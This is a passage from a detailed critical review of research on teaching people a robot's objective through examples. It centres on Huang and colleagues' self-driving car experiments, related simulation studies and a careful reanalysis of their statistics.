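Huang and colleagues ran a cross-test of this kind on the self-driving car before they showed any examples to people, and Huang's dissertation repeats it. The dissertation simulates the ideal learner and the five approximate-inference models. Each of these six learners sees seven sequences of examples, one built for each learner and one random. (The 2017 paper counts seven learners and eight sequences because it lists the strategy distance once for each effect.) A learner's score is the probability it assigns to the true weights after the last example.

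The ideal learner does equally well on all seven sequences. Even the random sequence lets it rule out every wrong candidate, although two thirds of the 21,216 environments involve no interaction with the other car and reveal little about how the robot trades safety against progress. The other five learners learn almost nothing from the random sequence. At least in this domain, a set's success with the ideal learner is therefore very weak evidence that the set is good.

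Huang concludes that the ideal learner is probably a poor model of people, whose performance is likely to depend on which examples they see. This expectation is sensible, but the cross-test doesn't check it.

Each learner does best on the sequence built for it, as intended. The two sequences built with Euclidean distance do best with the other learners, probably because they favour environments in which a wrong objective would put the car somewhere visibly different. Paths that are far apart on the road will often differ in strategy and score as well, so learners who compare strategies or scores also notice the difference. Paths with different scores, however, can look nearly the same. Huang reports the results as shades of grey rather than numbers, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

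### Learners who are more or less cautious than assumed

In the cross-test, each approximate learner has the threshold $\tau$ or sensitivity $\lambda$ that the robot assumed when it built that learner's sequence. Huang also tested learners whose value differs from the assumed one by a factor of two. Doubling $\tau$ or halving $\lambda$ makes a learner more cautious, so each example eliminates fewer candidates or lowers their probability by less. These more cautious learners assigned almost no probability to the true weights in the end, whichever sequence they saw.

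Learners who were less cautious than assumed generally did well on the sequences built with reward or Euclidean distance, but they still couldn't learn from the random sequence or from the single example that is enough for the ideal learner. The failure of the minimal set therefore doesn't depend on one particular setting. A sharp enough learner must succeed with that set, since the ideal learner does, but a learner twice as sharp as assumed still fails.

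The delivery robot shows why the two kinds of error have such different effects. Take the four environments with doubled stakes, which suit a viewer who overlooks shortfalls of up to one point. If the viewer actually overlooks shortfalls of up to two points, nine of the 16 candidates survive, and belief in the true objective is 0.11 instead of 1. If the viewer overlooks only half a point, nothing changes. Viewers with graded beliefs degrade more smoothly:

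| Viewer of the doubled-stakes set | More cautious than assumed | As assumed | Less cautious than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, assumed $\tau = 1$ | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Graded, assumed $\lambda = 1$ | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

A teacher who is unsure should therefore plan for a more cautious viewer and accept a few unnecessary examples. Devidze and colleagues' simulation also supported this approach.

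### Learners who overlook a feature

To simulate the passenger who ignores one of the car's features, Huang deleted either acceleration or turning from the learner's list of five. The other three (distance to the other car, distance from the goal and deviation from the initial speed) were never deleted, on the grounds that driving makes no sense without them. The robot kept the sequences it had built for learners who consider all five features. The learner could no longer find the true objective, so Huang scored it on whether it found the right trade-offs among the four remaining features.

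Teaching became much less effective for all the learners, and almost no sequence could teach the ideal one. In half of the environments chosen as teaching examples, the car did not follow the trajectory that the right trade-offs among the four features would produce. Often only the details differed. The car's strategy changed in only 21% of the environments when the learner ignored acceleration and in 14% when it ignored turning. But the ideal learner rules out the right trade-offs even when only the details differ.

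A longer sequence is worse for this learner. If each example independently has an even chance of contradicting the right trade-offs, the chance that no example contradicts them is 1 in 2 with one example and 1 in 32 with five.

The deleted features are also minor. The car's weights are −0.1 each for acceleration and turning, compared with −1 for deviating from its initial speed and −0.5 for distance from the goal, with all four features scaled from 0 to 1.

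Sequences built for the deterministic Euclidean learner were slightly more robust than the rest. When the learners ignored acceleration, the pattern of results resembled what Huang and colleagues found with human participants. Huang suggests that the participants may have overlooked acceleration, which is easy to do in a video and much harder in a moving car. This is plausible, but a similar pattern across a handful of sequences could have other causes.

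Huang also tested the opposite mismatch by changing the car's objective so that it ignored acceleration or turning, building new sequences, and giving them to learners who considered all five features. These learners did as well as learners without a mismatch. However, the scoring was lenient, because it accepted any weight on the extra feature as long as the other trade-offs were right. A passenger who wrongly believes that the car's objective penalizes turning could pass this test and still be surprised by a lane change.

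### When the best behaviour is the wrong thing to show

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) analyses mismatched features more generally. The true features are $\phi$, but the learner sees only $A\phi$, where the matrix $A$ in the simplest case deletes some of the features. The learner looks for behaviour whose feature totals match the teacher's as far as it can see, rather than eliminating candidates. It always finds such behaviour, but the true totals may still differ.

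Their smallest environment is a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner can only tell whether the robot is in the middle cell. The best behaviour is to head for the right end and then go back and forth between the last two cells, and the worst is to do the same at the left end. Both involve the same visits to the middle cell, so the learner can't distinguish them, and optimal examples may teach it the worst behaviour.

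The teacher can reduce the learner's error by showing a suboptimal example. Suppose the robot heads for the middle cell and then alternates between it and the cell to its right. The learner could confuse this with only one other fixed rule of movement, which alternates between the middle cell and the cell to its left, and confusing the two is a much smaller mistake. Minimal sets contain only optimal examples, so an algorithm that builds them could not choose this one.

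Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk:

$$\rho(A; w) = \max_{\substack{Av = 0 \\ \lVert v\rVert \le 1}} w^\top v.$$

Here $w$ is the vector of true weights, scaled to length 1, and $v$ is a change in feature totals that the learner can't see. The teaching risk $\rho$ is the most that an invisible change of unit size can raise the true score. It is 0 if nothing the learner overlooks affects the score. In the row of five cells it is 1, the maximum, because the only cell the learner can recognise carries no reward. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in its own view, the true scores of the two behaviours differ by at most $\rho$ times the distance between their full feature totals.

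They also prove two results that help to explain Huang's simulations. Whenever the teaching risk is above 0, the robot's optimal behaviour is suboptimal under every objective that the learner can express. A strict eliminator would therefore reject them all, however small the risk. But some objective in the learner's own terms makes that behaviour suboptimal by no more than an amount proportional to

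$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

which shrinks to 0 along with the risk. A learner who tolerates small shortfalls can settle on that objective. The first proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. In a finite grid this set has corners, so a learner with missing features will sometimes be lucky, much as the car's trajectory stayed the same in half of Huang's teaching environments.

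In simulations on 20-by-20 grids with 100 features, Haug and colleagues had learners with random matrices $A$ try to match optimal behaviour. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many did well even at fairly high risk, so the guarantee is pessimistic. This is especially true when later rewards are hardly discounted, because a learner then only has to recognise some good cell, even a distant one.

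Haug and colleagues' remedy is to teach features as well as behaviour. In each round, the teacher tells the learner about the feature that would reduce the teaching risk most, and the learner tries again to match the same behaviour. Over 100 random grids, this worked significantly better than naming features at random. It did nearly as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's response to every possible feature. They suggest that teaching a feature to a person could mean pointing out a quantity the person hadn't considered. A viewer who never notices mud might learn more from one sentence about it than from any number of repeats.

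### Learners who imitate instead of inferring an objective

All of these learners assume that behaviour reflects some trade-off between features. A viewer might instead remember what the robot did and expect it to do the same in similar situations. In the delivery example, suppose two patches of mud lie in a row and the way round is 4 steps longer. A viewer who has worked out that each patch counts as 3 extra steps expects the robot to go round, since crossing both would count as 6. A viewer who copies the nearest example remembers B, where the way round was also 4 steps longer and the robot crossed, and wrongly expects it to cross again.

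Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested what happens when a set built for one of these two kinds of learner is given to the other. Their IRL learner uses the maximum-entropy method. Their imitator predicts actions from those taken in similar situations, without modelling a goal. They built the IRL learner's sets with SCOT, cutting them off at a fixed size or adding random trajectories to reach it. For the imitator, they built sets greedily, each time adding the situation that most reduced its errors on the remaining situations.

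Lage and colleagues compared the learners in three domains: a 9-by-9 gridworld with five colours of tile, a small Pac-Man game, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the program switches two drugs on or off according to six blood measurements. Each learner's score was the share of unseen situations in which it predicted the right action. The figures below come from the sets that they later showed to people, which had 12 situations in the treatment simulator and 24 in the gridworld.

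| Set built for | Learner who receives it | Treatment simulator | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Imitator | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Imitator | IRL learner | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| IRL learner | IRL learner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| IRL learner | Imitator | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| (Random guessing) | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the gridworld, learners do little better than guessing when given a set built for a different kind of learner. In the treatment simulator, the imitator's accuracy falls by only 0.13 when it gets the IRL set, but the IRL learner loses more than half its accuracy with the imitator's set.

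Lage and colleagues chose these sets because they showed the mismatch clearly, so the figures probably overstate the typical gap. Averages over 75 runs per condition showed the same general pattern, with two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the IRL learner did about as well with the imitator's set as with its own. In the treatment simulator, an imitator that saw four-step trajectories from an IRL set predicted many actions wrongly, but its treatment plan performed about as well as the original.

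When each learner received example sets built for it, imitators were more accurate than IRL learners in Pac-Man and the treatment simulator. IRL learners were more accurate in the gridworld, where imitators lacked important information about the layout.

The value of extra examples also depended on the learner. In the gridworld, the imitator improved each time Lage and colleagues enlarged its set, up to their maximum of 60 situations. An example that is redundant for the ideal learner can still show an imitator a situation it hasn't seen, while a repeated example can't.

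### One set for several kinds of learner

Viewers can also differ in what they believe about the robot's world. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, ask when a single set of examples can teach a whole class of such learners. In their simplest case, two learners disagree only about how reliably one action leads towards the larger of two rewards. One thinks it always succeeds, and the other thinks it succeeds with probability $p$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second learner does better to go for the smaller reward when $p$ is below about 14%. An example of the action towards the larger reward then teaches the first learner the right objective but misleads the second. An example of the action towards the smaller reward does the opposite, and leaving out both examples teaches neither learner.

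Lopes and Melo prove that for any set of examples that leaves out at least one state, as minimal sets normally do, there are two IRL learners who reach different conclusions about what to do. But the proof constructs the pair to disagree about exactly the state that the set leaves out, so it doesn't show how often real viewers differ in this way.

*Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) simulates a robot that moves towards either a plate or a cup while a person tries to work out which. The robot chooses among six movements without being told which of two ways the person learns. Over 100,000 simulated users, it taught better when it took both ways of learning into account, because it could pick a movement that worked for either. All the simulated users learned in one of these two ways, so the test doesn't cover learners the designer didn't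 anticipate.

"Robust" in the title of Larian and colleagues' 2026 paper refers to the different problem of whether an objective learned in some environments still works in others. They used 50 maps containing lava in addition to the 50 grid worlds, and their algorithm again left almost no loss in the held-out maps. The same amount of feedback drawn at random left a clear loss in both domains. They also sampled 200 layouts of a six-cell grid and computed what every optimal trajectory in each layout would reveal. The weights that remained possible formed a narrow wedge in some layouts and a wide one in others.

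In one small grid, a single random demonstration already narrowed the weights to a thin region, and increasing the number to 20 changed little. That result holds for a learner who turns every demonstration into exact constraints. The experiments don't vary the learner or let it misread anything, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. The paper therefore strengthens the case for varied environments but gives no evidence on whether viewers need redundant examples.

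### Which learner people resemble

A simulated learner behaves as its programmer specified, so simulation cannot show which kind of learner people resemble. Studies usually adopt an assumption about this from earlier work. Narayan, for instance, follows earlier work in assuming that people learn through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In Lage and colleagues' study with people, some participants described reasoning similar to IRL, and others described something closer to imitation.

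Huang compared several models with data from the driving experiments, in which participants rated how well possible trajectories matched the car's style. The ratings correlated only weakly with the predictions of the five approximate-inference models, at between 0.34 and 0.40. A model with no objective did about as well, at 0.40. It predicts that the car will repeat the strategy it used in the same class of environment, and it gives higher ratings to paths close to those already shown. Huang then combined this model with each approximate-inference model by taking the lower of their two predictions, so that a trajectory counts as likely only if both models rate it as likely. The correlation was then between 0.40 and 0.61, depending on the approximate-inference model used. Huang devised this hybrid after seeing how the same participants generalised, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

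## The driving experiment: one ideal example against sets built for imperfect viewers

Those ratings come from an online experiment that Huang and colleagues published in 2017 and again, with further simulations, in a 2019 journal article. Participants watched a simulated self-driving car and then tried to recognise how it would drive elsewhere. One group saw only the single example an ideal learner needs, while other groups saw sets built for less exact viewers.

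### The car and the traffic around it

The car drives on a three-lane highway with one other car. It always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and its goal is either to move into the right lane or to keep driving forward. The other car starts in one of the three lanes, at one of 16 distances ahead or behind, and at one of 13 speeds. It either holds that speed or changes to one of four final speeds over one of four lengths of time, which makes 17 possibilities. The number of environments is therefore

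$$2 \times 3 \times 16 \times 13 \times 17 = 21{,}216.$$

They fall into four classes, with two strategies in each. Huang gives the size of each class.

| Class | Situation | Environments | The car's two strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | The other car is in the right lane, where the car wants to go | 3,536 | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | The other car is ahead in the middle lane | 1,768 | Stay behind it, or change lanes and pass |
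| Tailgating | The other car is behind in the middle lane | 1,768 | Change lanes, or speed up |
| Other | The other car is not in the way | 14,144 | Move right or drive on, depending on the goal |

The car's objective has five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, turning, deviation from its initial speed and distance from its goal. Closeness is highest when the two cars are in the same place, and it falls off more slowly in front of and behind the other car than to its sides. Closeness has a weight of −64, but it isn't scaled from 0 to 1 like the other four features, so this doesn't mean that keeping clear counts 64 times as much as holding a steady speed. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting car as not overly cautious about staying away from others.

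### One example against several

The greedy method needed only one example for the ideal learner. In that example, every wrong candidate would have produced at least a slightly different trajectory. For the five approximate-inference models, the method chose larger sets of up to eight examples.

If several environments eliminate every wrong candidate, the ideal learner's belief in the true objective reaches 1 in all of them, so the method ranks them equally. A driving instructor would pick the one where the differences are easiest to see, but the method could pick one where they are nearly invisible. The example that participants saw could therefore have been unusually poor or unusually good for human viewers, among many that are equally useful to the ideal learner.

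The difference in size was partly built in, since Huang and colleagues had tuned the approximate models to produce many distinct examples.

### The test

Huang and colleagues tested whether participants could recognize the car's driving style. Asking people to write down five weights after watching a few videos would make little sense, and the researchers rejected having participants drive the way they thought the car would, because people find it harder to drive like others than like themselves. After the examples, each participant saw six new environments, one for each of the two strategies in merging, braking and tailgating traffic. In each environment, the participant picked which of four possible trajectories, two per strategy, best matched the car's driving style. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that each trajectory matched.

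A correct choice scored the participant's confidence in it, and a wrong choice scored minus that confidence. A participant who guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so with a constant confidence of 4 the average score is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 4 - \tfrac34 \cdot 4 = -2.$$

Someone who always recognises the right strategy but can't tell its two trajectories apart is right half the time and averages 0. Scores can range from −7 to 7, but Huang's chart of the group averages covers only −2.5 to 1.5, so even the best groups were far from recognising the car's behaviour reliably.

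Huang and colleagues combined accuracy and confidence into one score because a mistake is less harmful when the person making it is unsure. This is reasonable for a passenger, who can stay alert if they know they can't predict the car. But it makes the scores harder to interpret. If two groups are both right a quarter of the time, one with a confidence of 6 and the other with a confidence of 3, they average −3 and −1.5, even though the second group has learned no more about the car than the first. Huang and colleagues report only the combined score, so some of the differences between groups may be differences in caution.

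They also made sure the wrong trajectories scored below a threshold under the car's true objective, so that the four options wouldn't look too similar. This probably helped, although trajectories with quite different scores can still look alike on the road.

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, for six groups, one per set of examples. Each participant saw only one set, because examples of the same objective would have interfered with each other. At the end, participants had to name the car's two possible goals. Excluding the 30 who got this wrong left 161 people, about 27 per group, with an average age of 37.

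Excluding people at the end is slightly risky in this design. Participants who saw one example had less opportunity to learn the two goals than those who saw eight, so the groups may have lost different numbers and kinds of people. Huang and colleagues report only the total number excluded.

The researchers later recruited 33 more people, and kept 28, for a group that saw eight examples from randomly chosen environments. This group represents people who get to know the car from whatever traffic it meets.

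### What the groups scored

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Three distance measures, across the approximate models | Euclidean best, reward worst; $p = 0.07$ |
| Threshold or gradual loss of belief | No effect; threshold very slightly better |
| Best approximate model against the ideal learner's example | Best model better; $p = 0.025$ |
| Best approximate model against eight random examples | Best model better, but not significantly; $p = 0.23$ |
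| Ideal learner's example against eight random examples | Ideal learner's example seemed worse; no test reported |
| Number of examples and score | No correlation; $r = 0.03$ |

The best model used Euclidean distance with a threshold, so it ignored small differences in the car's path. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the ideal learner's single example, even though they showed more examples. Huang and colleagues concluded that allowing for imprecise viewers helps only if the model represents the right kind of imprecision.

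Huang and colleagues' explanations for the ranking are plausible, but they came up with them after seeing the results, and the differences they explain are weak or absent. Viewers may keep a wrong objective in mind because its trajectory looks like the one they saw, not because the two trajectories have similar scores, which would favour Euclidean distance over reward distance. Viewers also seem likely to notice differences that the strategy distance ignores, such as how much room the car leaves when it merges behind another. And they may find it easier to keep track of which objectives are still possible than to remember a whole set of probabilities, which would favour a threshold.

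The degrees of freedom in the test behind the $p$-value of 0.07 are also puzzling. The reported statistic, $F(2,163) = 2.69$, implies at least 163 participants, but Huang and colleagues kept only 161, and some of those saw the ideal learner's example and so don't belong in this comparison. The analysis may have counted the strategy group twice, because its one model fills two places in the two-by-three design. If so, the test overstates the amount of data, and the evidence for any difference between the distance measures is probably a little weaker than it looks.

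### Picking the best of five

The most important comparison for minimal sets, between the ideal learner's example and the best model's set, has $p = 0.025$. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in 40 experiments, provided the researchers had chosen which two groups to compare beforehand. But Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models by looking at the scores, then tested it on those same scores, which makes a gap this large more likely to appear by chance.

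The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the $p$-value by the number of comparisons, here five. This gives 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction is harsh here because all five comparisons share one group, and because a model that did much worse than the ideal learner's example would never have been the winner. Counting only differences in the model's favour halves the figure to about 0.06, assuming that the original test counted both directions. Either way, the result is no longer clearly significant.

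The winning model had some prior support, because the two Euclidean models had already done best in the simulated cross-test. If Huang and colleagues had named these two as their favourites before the experiment with people, they would have needed to correct for only two comparisons, and the $p$-value would have been 0.05. But their hypothesis was that accounting for imprecision improves performance, and they explicitly left open which models would work. The results for four of the five models gave that general hypothesis little support.

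Huang and colleagues could have settled the question by testing the best model against the ideal learner's example again with new participants, whose scores had played no part in choosing the model. Their follow-up experiment instead reused the old scores for the best model and tested something else.

### Eight random examples

Only a third of the environments involve any interaction between the two cars, so the random group's eight examples include fewer than three of these on average. The rest mostly show how the car drives when nothing is in its way. If people still learn more from these eight examples than from the one that identifies the objective exactly for an ideal learner, then choosing the minimal set is worse than choosing examples at random.

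Huang and colleagues write that the ideal learner's example "seems to perform poorly compared to random" but don't report a test of the difference. The other two comparisons allow a rough estimate of its size. The follow-up experiment's statistics imply that the best model's group had 30 people. With about 27 people in the ideal learner's group and similar spreads in all groups, the best model's group did better than the ideal learner's group by about 0.6 standard deviations and better than the random group by about 0.3. The random group therefore did about 0.3 standard deviations better than the ideal learner's group. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

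The best model's examples did not significantly outperform random ones ($p = 0.23$), but the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit. By the same estimate, an experiment with fewer than 30 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation and will usually miss one of 0.3. The result therefore leaves open whether choosing examples helps, which is awkward for a method meant to teach people faster than ordinary exposure does.

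The random group also differed from the others in ways unrelated to the examples. Its members signed up later and were 33 years old on average, rather than 37. Huang and colleagues did not randomly assign people between this group and the first six.

Because a single random sequence might be unusually helpful or unhelpful, they drew 1,000, ranked them by the ideal learner's final belief in the true objective and used the one in the middle. But that belief is a poor measure of how helpful a sequence is. In the cross-test, the ideal learner became certain of the true objective after the random sequence, just as it did after all the other sequences tested. Every sequence ranked above the middle one must also make it certain, so at least half of the 1,000 are tied. The ranking can exclude some bad sequences, but it doesn't show which of the tied ones would be typical for a person.

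### One sequence per method

All the participants in a group saw the same examples, so the experiment tested 161 people but only six sequences, one for each method. The statistical tests treat participants as a sample from a larger population. They can therefore show whether other people would probably do better with these particular examples from the best model than with the one example from the ideal learner, but not whether the best model's method would usually produce better examples.

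Suppose that the best model's set happened to include a merge that closely resembled one of the six test environments. Everyone shown that set would benefit, and adding participants would make the advantage more statistically significant but no more general. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of its particular examples, an experimenter would have to generate several sequences with each method, for instance by using different samples of 1,000 candidate objectives, and show them to different people.

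The car also had the same objective throughout the experiment. A very cautious car would follow different strategies in many of the 21,216 environments, so the methods would choose different examples for it. It is unknown whether the same model would still perform best. There were also only six test environments, one per strategy, which raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

No one appears to have replicated the driving experiment or independently re-analysed its data. Huang's dissertation reports the same groups and results, and its comparison of learner models, including the hybrid one, uses the same ratings. *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, a 2016 workshop abstract by Huang, Held and colleagues, had already reported that models of noisy inference can help and that coverage matters as well, but it contains no figures that could serve as a second set of results. In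 the journal version, Huang and colleagues conclude that their candidate models don't fully capture how people extrapolate from examples.

More recently, Lee and colleagues tested another way of choosing examples, in three other domains. Narayan gave all participants the same fixed curriculum about robots in grid worlds and varied the exercises that went with it. Neither repeated the comparison between one ideal example and a larger set, so the evidence for that comparison in driving still comes from the 2017 groups.

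### What the example count says about repetition

Since the sets differed in size, Huang and colleagues checked whether people simply did better with more examples. They found a correlation of 0.03 and took this to suggest that the quality of examples matters more than the quantity. The result seems to be evidence against the idea that minimal sets fail because they contain no repetition.

But the correlation is based on at most seven set sizes, because each set, including the random one, has only one size. For seven independent points, a correlation of 0.03 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to 0.77, so the data are compatible with both a strong benefit from more examples and considerable harm.

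The way Huang and colleagues calculated the correlation probably also pulled it towards zero. They used one point for each combination of set and test environment, so each set contributes six points with the same number of examples. Some test environments are harder than others, and set size can't explain those differences. If a quarter of the variation among the points came from differences between sets, the correlation could not exceed 0.5, even if size explained the differences between sets perfectly.

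The number of examples also doesn't reflect what they show. One set may show eight tricky merges, another may show eight drives along a nearly empty road, and a third may repeat what it has already shown. No two groups differed only in how often they saw the same examples, so the experiment didn't test repetition on its own. The result is evidence against the idea that adding examples of any kind reliably helps a lot, as are the modest scores of most approximate models.

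The idea that viewers need repetition because they sometimes miss an example also explains less here than it would for a larger minimal set, because there is only one example to miss. If viewers miss an example 10% of the time, nine out of ten will see the whole set. Missed examples could be the main reason the group did badly only if a large share of participants missed their only video, and the question about the car's goals should have removed at least some of those participants.

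Repetition could matter much more if viewers see the example but trust their conclusions only partly. Take the graded viewer from the delivery robot example, with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1. If 999 wrong candidates start out as probable as the true one, and the example contradicts them all, the viewer's belief in the true objective after $r$ showings is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 999\,(1/9)^r}.$$

| Showings of the one example | Belief in the true objective |
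|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.98 |

This viewer learns almost nothing from seeing the example once but is nearly certain of the objective after seeing it five times. The real test is easier, because participants only have to pick the right trajectory out of four, not single out one objective in a thousand. The correlation of 0.03 is not evidence for or against this prediction, because none of the groups watched one example five times.

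The calculation assumes that the viewer can distinguish the trajectory shown from those that wrong objectives would have produced. If some of the differences in the ideal learner's example were too small to see, such as a slightly wider curve or slightly more braking, repeating the example wouldn't have helped. The success of the set built with Euclidean distance fits this explanation, since that model selects environments where wrong objectives lead to visibly different paths. But its set was also larger and included other traffic situations, so its advantage can't be attributed to visibility alone.

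A single example also shows only one of the six strategies the test covers. Someone who has watched the car merge in front of another hasn't seen what it does when a slow car blocks its lane or when another car comes up close behind. The ideal learner works this out from the weights, but a person who hasn't inferred them as exactly has to guess, and may assume the car always behaves as it did in the video.

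The ideal learner's set therefore differed from the others in repetition, visibility and range of strategies at once. To separate these, an experimenter could show one group the ideal learner's example once and compare other groups with it. A second group would see the same example eight times, which would change only the repetition. A third would see a different example of the same strategy, in which wrong objectives lead to obviously different paths. This would mainly change the visibility. A fourth would see the original example plus one of each missing strategy, which would test whether people need to see the range of the car's behaviour. Huang and colleagues' follow-up experiment came closest to this last comparison.

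## Missing contrasts: what viewers assume about behaviour they never see

The idea for that follow-up came from a pattern Huang and colleagues noticed in the scores they already had. Participants tended to do well in a test environment if they had seen an example of the strategy the car used there. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than participants who had seen neither. For example, participants who had seen the car merge only in front of a neighbouring car were worse at recognising a merge behind one than participants who had seen no merges. Huang and colleagues concluded that people who see only one strategy tend to think the car always uses it in that kind of traffic.

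The example must have taught these participants something that was wrong for the test. Missing the example can't explain this result, because a viewer who looks away during the merge in front knows as much about merging as one who was never shown it.

Under the test's scoring, the single assumption that the car will merge in front could produce both halves of the pattern. If confidence is again constant at 4, a guesser averages −2. A viewer who expects the car to merge in front picks one of the two trajectories that do so. This viewer scores −4 when the car merges behind, because they are always wrong, and averages 0 when it merges in front, because they are right half the time.

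### Counting helpful examples

To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues counted the "helpful" examples for each strategy. Let $n_A$ be the number of examples in a set that show strategy $A$, and $n_B$ the number that show the opposite strategy in the same class of traffic. The count for $A$ is

$$H(A) = \begin{cases} n_A & \text{if } n_A > 0,\\ -n_B & \text{if } n_A = 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a set contains three examples in which a car is tailgated, and it changes lanes in all three. The count is 3 for changing lanes and −3 for speeding up. If the teacher swaps one of these examples for one in which the tailgated car speeds up, the counts become 2 and 1, so the count for speeding up rises by four while the set stays the same size. If the set has no tailgating examples, both counts are 0.

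The count correlated strongly with participants' scores ($r = 0.83$, $p = 1.4 \times 10^{-11}$), while the total number of examples had a correlation of only 0.03 with them. But Huang and colleagues devised the count after looking at the same scores, and its minus sign reflects the pattern they had just noticed. The correlation therefore shows how well the formula fits those scores, and it might fit new participants' scores less well.

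The $p$-value also overstates the strength of the evidence. It matches a calculation that treats the 42 points, one for each combination of seven sets and six test environments, as independent, but the six points for each set come from the same people, and the counts for two opposite strategies come from the same examples. Still, the formula has no adjustable constants, so a correlation this high is hard to attribute to chance. The formula's finer predictions, such as that three examples of the opposite strategy do more harm than one, are less certain.

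### Why the ideal learner needs no contrast

The ideal learner can predict a merge behind without having seen one, because it plans with the weights it inferred from the merge in front. It infers them from the car's exact path. A car that put more weight on distance would have left a little more room as it merged, and one that put less weight on it would have left a little less, so a single path can limit the weight from above and below. A viewer who takes in only that the car merged in front learns only that merging in front was at least as good as merging behind in that traffic, which would also be true of a car that never gives way.

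Seeing only one strategy can mislead even a viewer who reasons perfectly. In the delivery robot example, the robot goes round the mud in A, where the detour is 2 steps longer, and crosses it in B, where the detour is 4 steps longer. The viewer starts by considering four possible mud penalties equally likely.

| Examples seen | Mud penalties left | Belief in the right route in A's environment | Belief in the right route in B's environment |
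|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Only B (the robot crosses) | 1, 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only A (the robot goes round) | 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A and B | 3 | 1 | 1 |

After seeing B, the ideal learner is closer to the true penalty, but its belief that the robot will go round in A's environment has fallen from 3/4 to 1/2. So the unseen-strategy effect doesn't prove that people fail to infer objectives. People who infer an objective from the car's strategy alone, ignoring the details of its path, would show the effect too.

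The minimal set for the delivery robot includes both strategies because a choice between two routes bounds the mud penalty from only one side. In the driving study, the ideal learner could work out both bounds from one path, so its set could leave out the contrast. The missing contrast there is partly a consequence of differences too fine to see, since a viewer who could measure the car's path exactly wouldn't need to see it merge behind.

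### Adding an example of every strategy

Huang and colleagues changed the selection method so that it would cover every strategy. The robot now chooses examples to maximise

$$P(w^* \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \;+\; \nu \sum_{c} \mathbf{1}[\text{some } \xi_i \text{ follows strategy } c],$$

where $w^*$ stands for the true weights and the sum runs over the eight strategies, counting 1 for each one that appears in the set. The switch $\nu$ is 0 as long as another example would noticeably raise the modelled viewer's belief in the true objective. It becomes 1 once the gain falls below a small threshold $\epsilon$.

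At first, the robot chooses examples as before. When further examples would hardly help the modelled viewer, it starts filling in the missing strategies. An example of a missing strategy now adds a full point, which is more than any increase in a probability can add, so the robot chooses it over any example of a strategy already shown. If several environments would show a missing strategy, the robot picks the one that most improves the modelled viewer's belief. The extra examples teach this viewer little or nothing, but they are meant to help people who don't learn as the model assumes.

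Coverage alone does not identify an objective. Suppose the delivery robot's teacher shows A and then an environment in which the way round the mud is 20 steps longer, so the robot crosses. The viewer has seen both strategies, but penalties of 3, 5 and 7 all fit, so the point at which the robot switches between them is still unknown. In B's environment, an ideal learner would give the right route a probability of only 1/3. Huang and colleagues' rule puts belief first, so it favours examples that help to locate this point.

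### The follow-up study

To test coverage, Huang and colleagues recruited 63 more people and kept 53 of them, in two new groups. One group saw the best viewer model's set, extended until it covered every strategy. The other saw eight examples, one from a randomly chosen environment for each strategy. Both took the same test as before. Huang and colleagues compared the new groups with two from the earlier experiments, one that had seen the best model's original set and one that had seen the eight random examples.

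The table compares three of these groups with the random one. The sizes are rough estimates from the reported $p$-values, assuming that the groups had similar spreads and that the two new ones were about equally large.

| Examples shown | $p$ against eight random examples | Estimated advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Best viewer model | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| Coverage, randomly chosen environments | 0.159 | 0.4 |
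| Coverage plus best viewer model | 0.049 | 0.55 |

The study gives little evidence that the viewer model adds anything once a set covers every strategy. Only coverage combined with the best model did significantly better than random examples, so Huang and colleagues inferred that both are useful. But one result can be significant and another non-significant even when the two groups hardly differ. The two coverage groups are only about 0.15 standard deviations apart by this estimate, and chance alone would produce a larger gap more than half the time.

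A $p$-value of 0.049 is also fragile. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses. Correcting for only the two comparisons between the new groups and the random one would double the $p$-value to 0.098.

Their overall test of coverage compared the groups with coverage to those without, pooling all four. The printed result is $F(1,107) = 1.82$, $p = .07$, but an $F$ of 1.82 with these degrees of freedom gives a $p$-value of about 0.18. The $F$ is most likely a mislabelled $t$, since a $t$ of 1.82 with 107 degrees of freedom does give 0.07. The matching $F$ would be 3.31. Huang's dissertation repeats the line unchanged. Whether the statistic is a $t$ or an $F$, the evidence for coverage falls short of the usual threshold, and if it is an $F$, the evidence is weak.

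The apparent effect of coverage could have other causes. Everyone in the coverage groups signed up after the earlier experiments, so the effect could reflect a difference between waves of recruits. Coverage also gave participants more informative traffic to watch. The random group and the random-coverage group both saw eight examples, but a random-coverage set was certain to include six in which the other car was in the way, while a random set averages fewer than three. Seeing more of these encounters may have helped participants, whether or not the encounters contrasted with each other.

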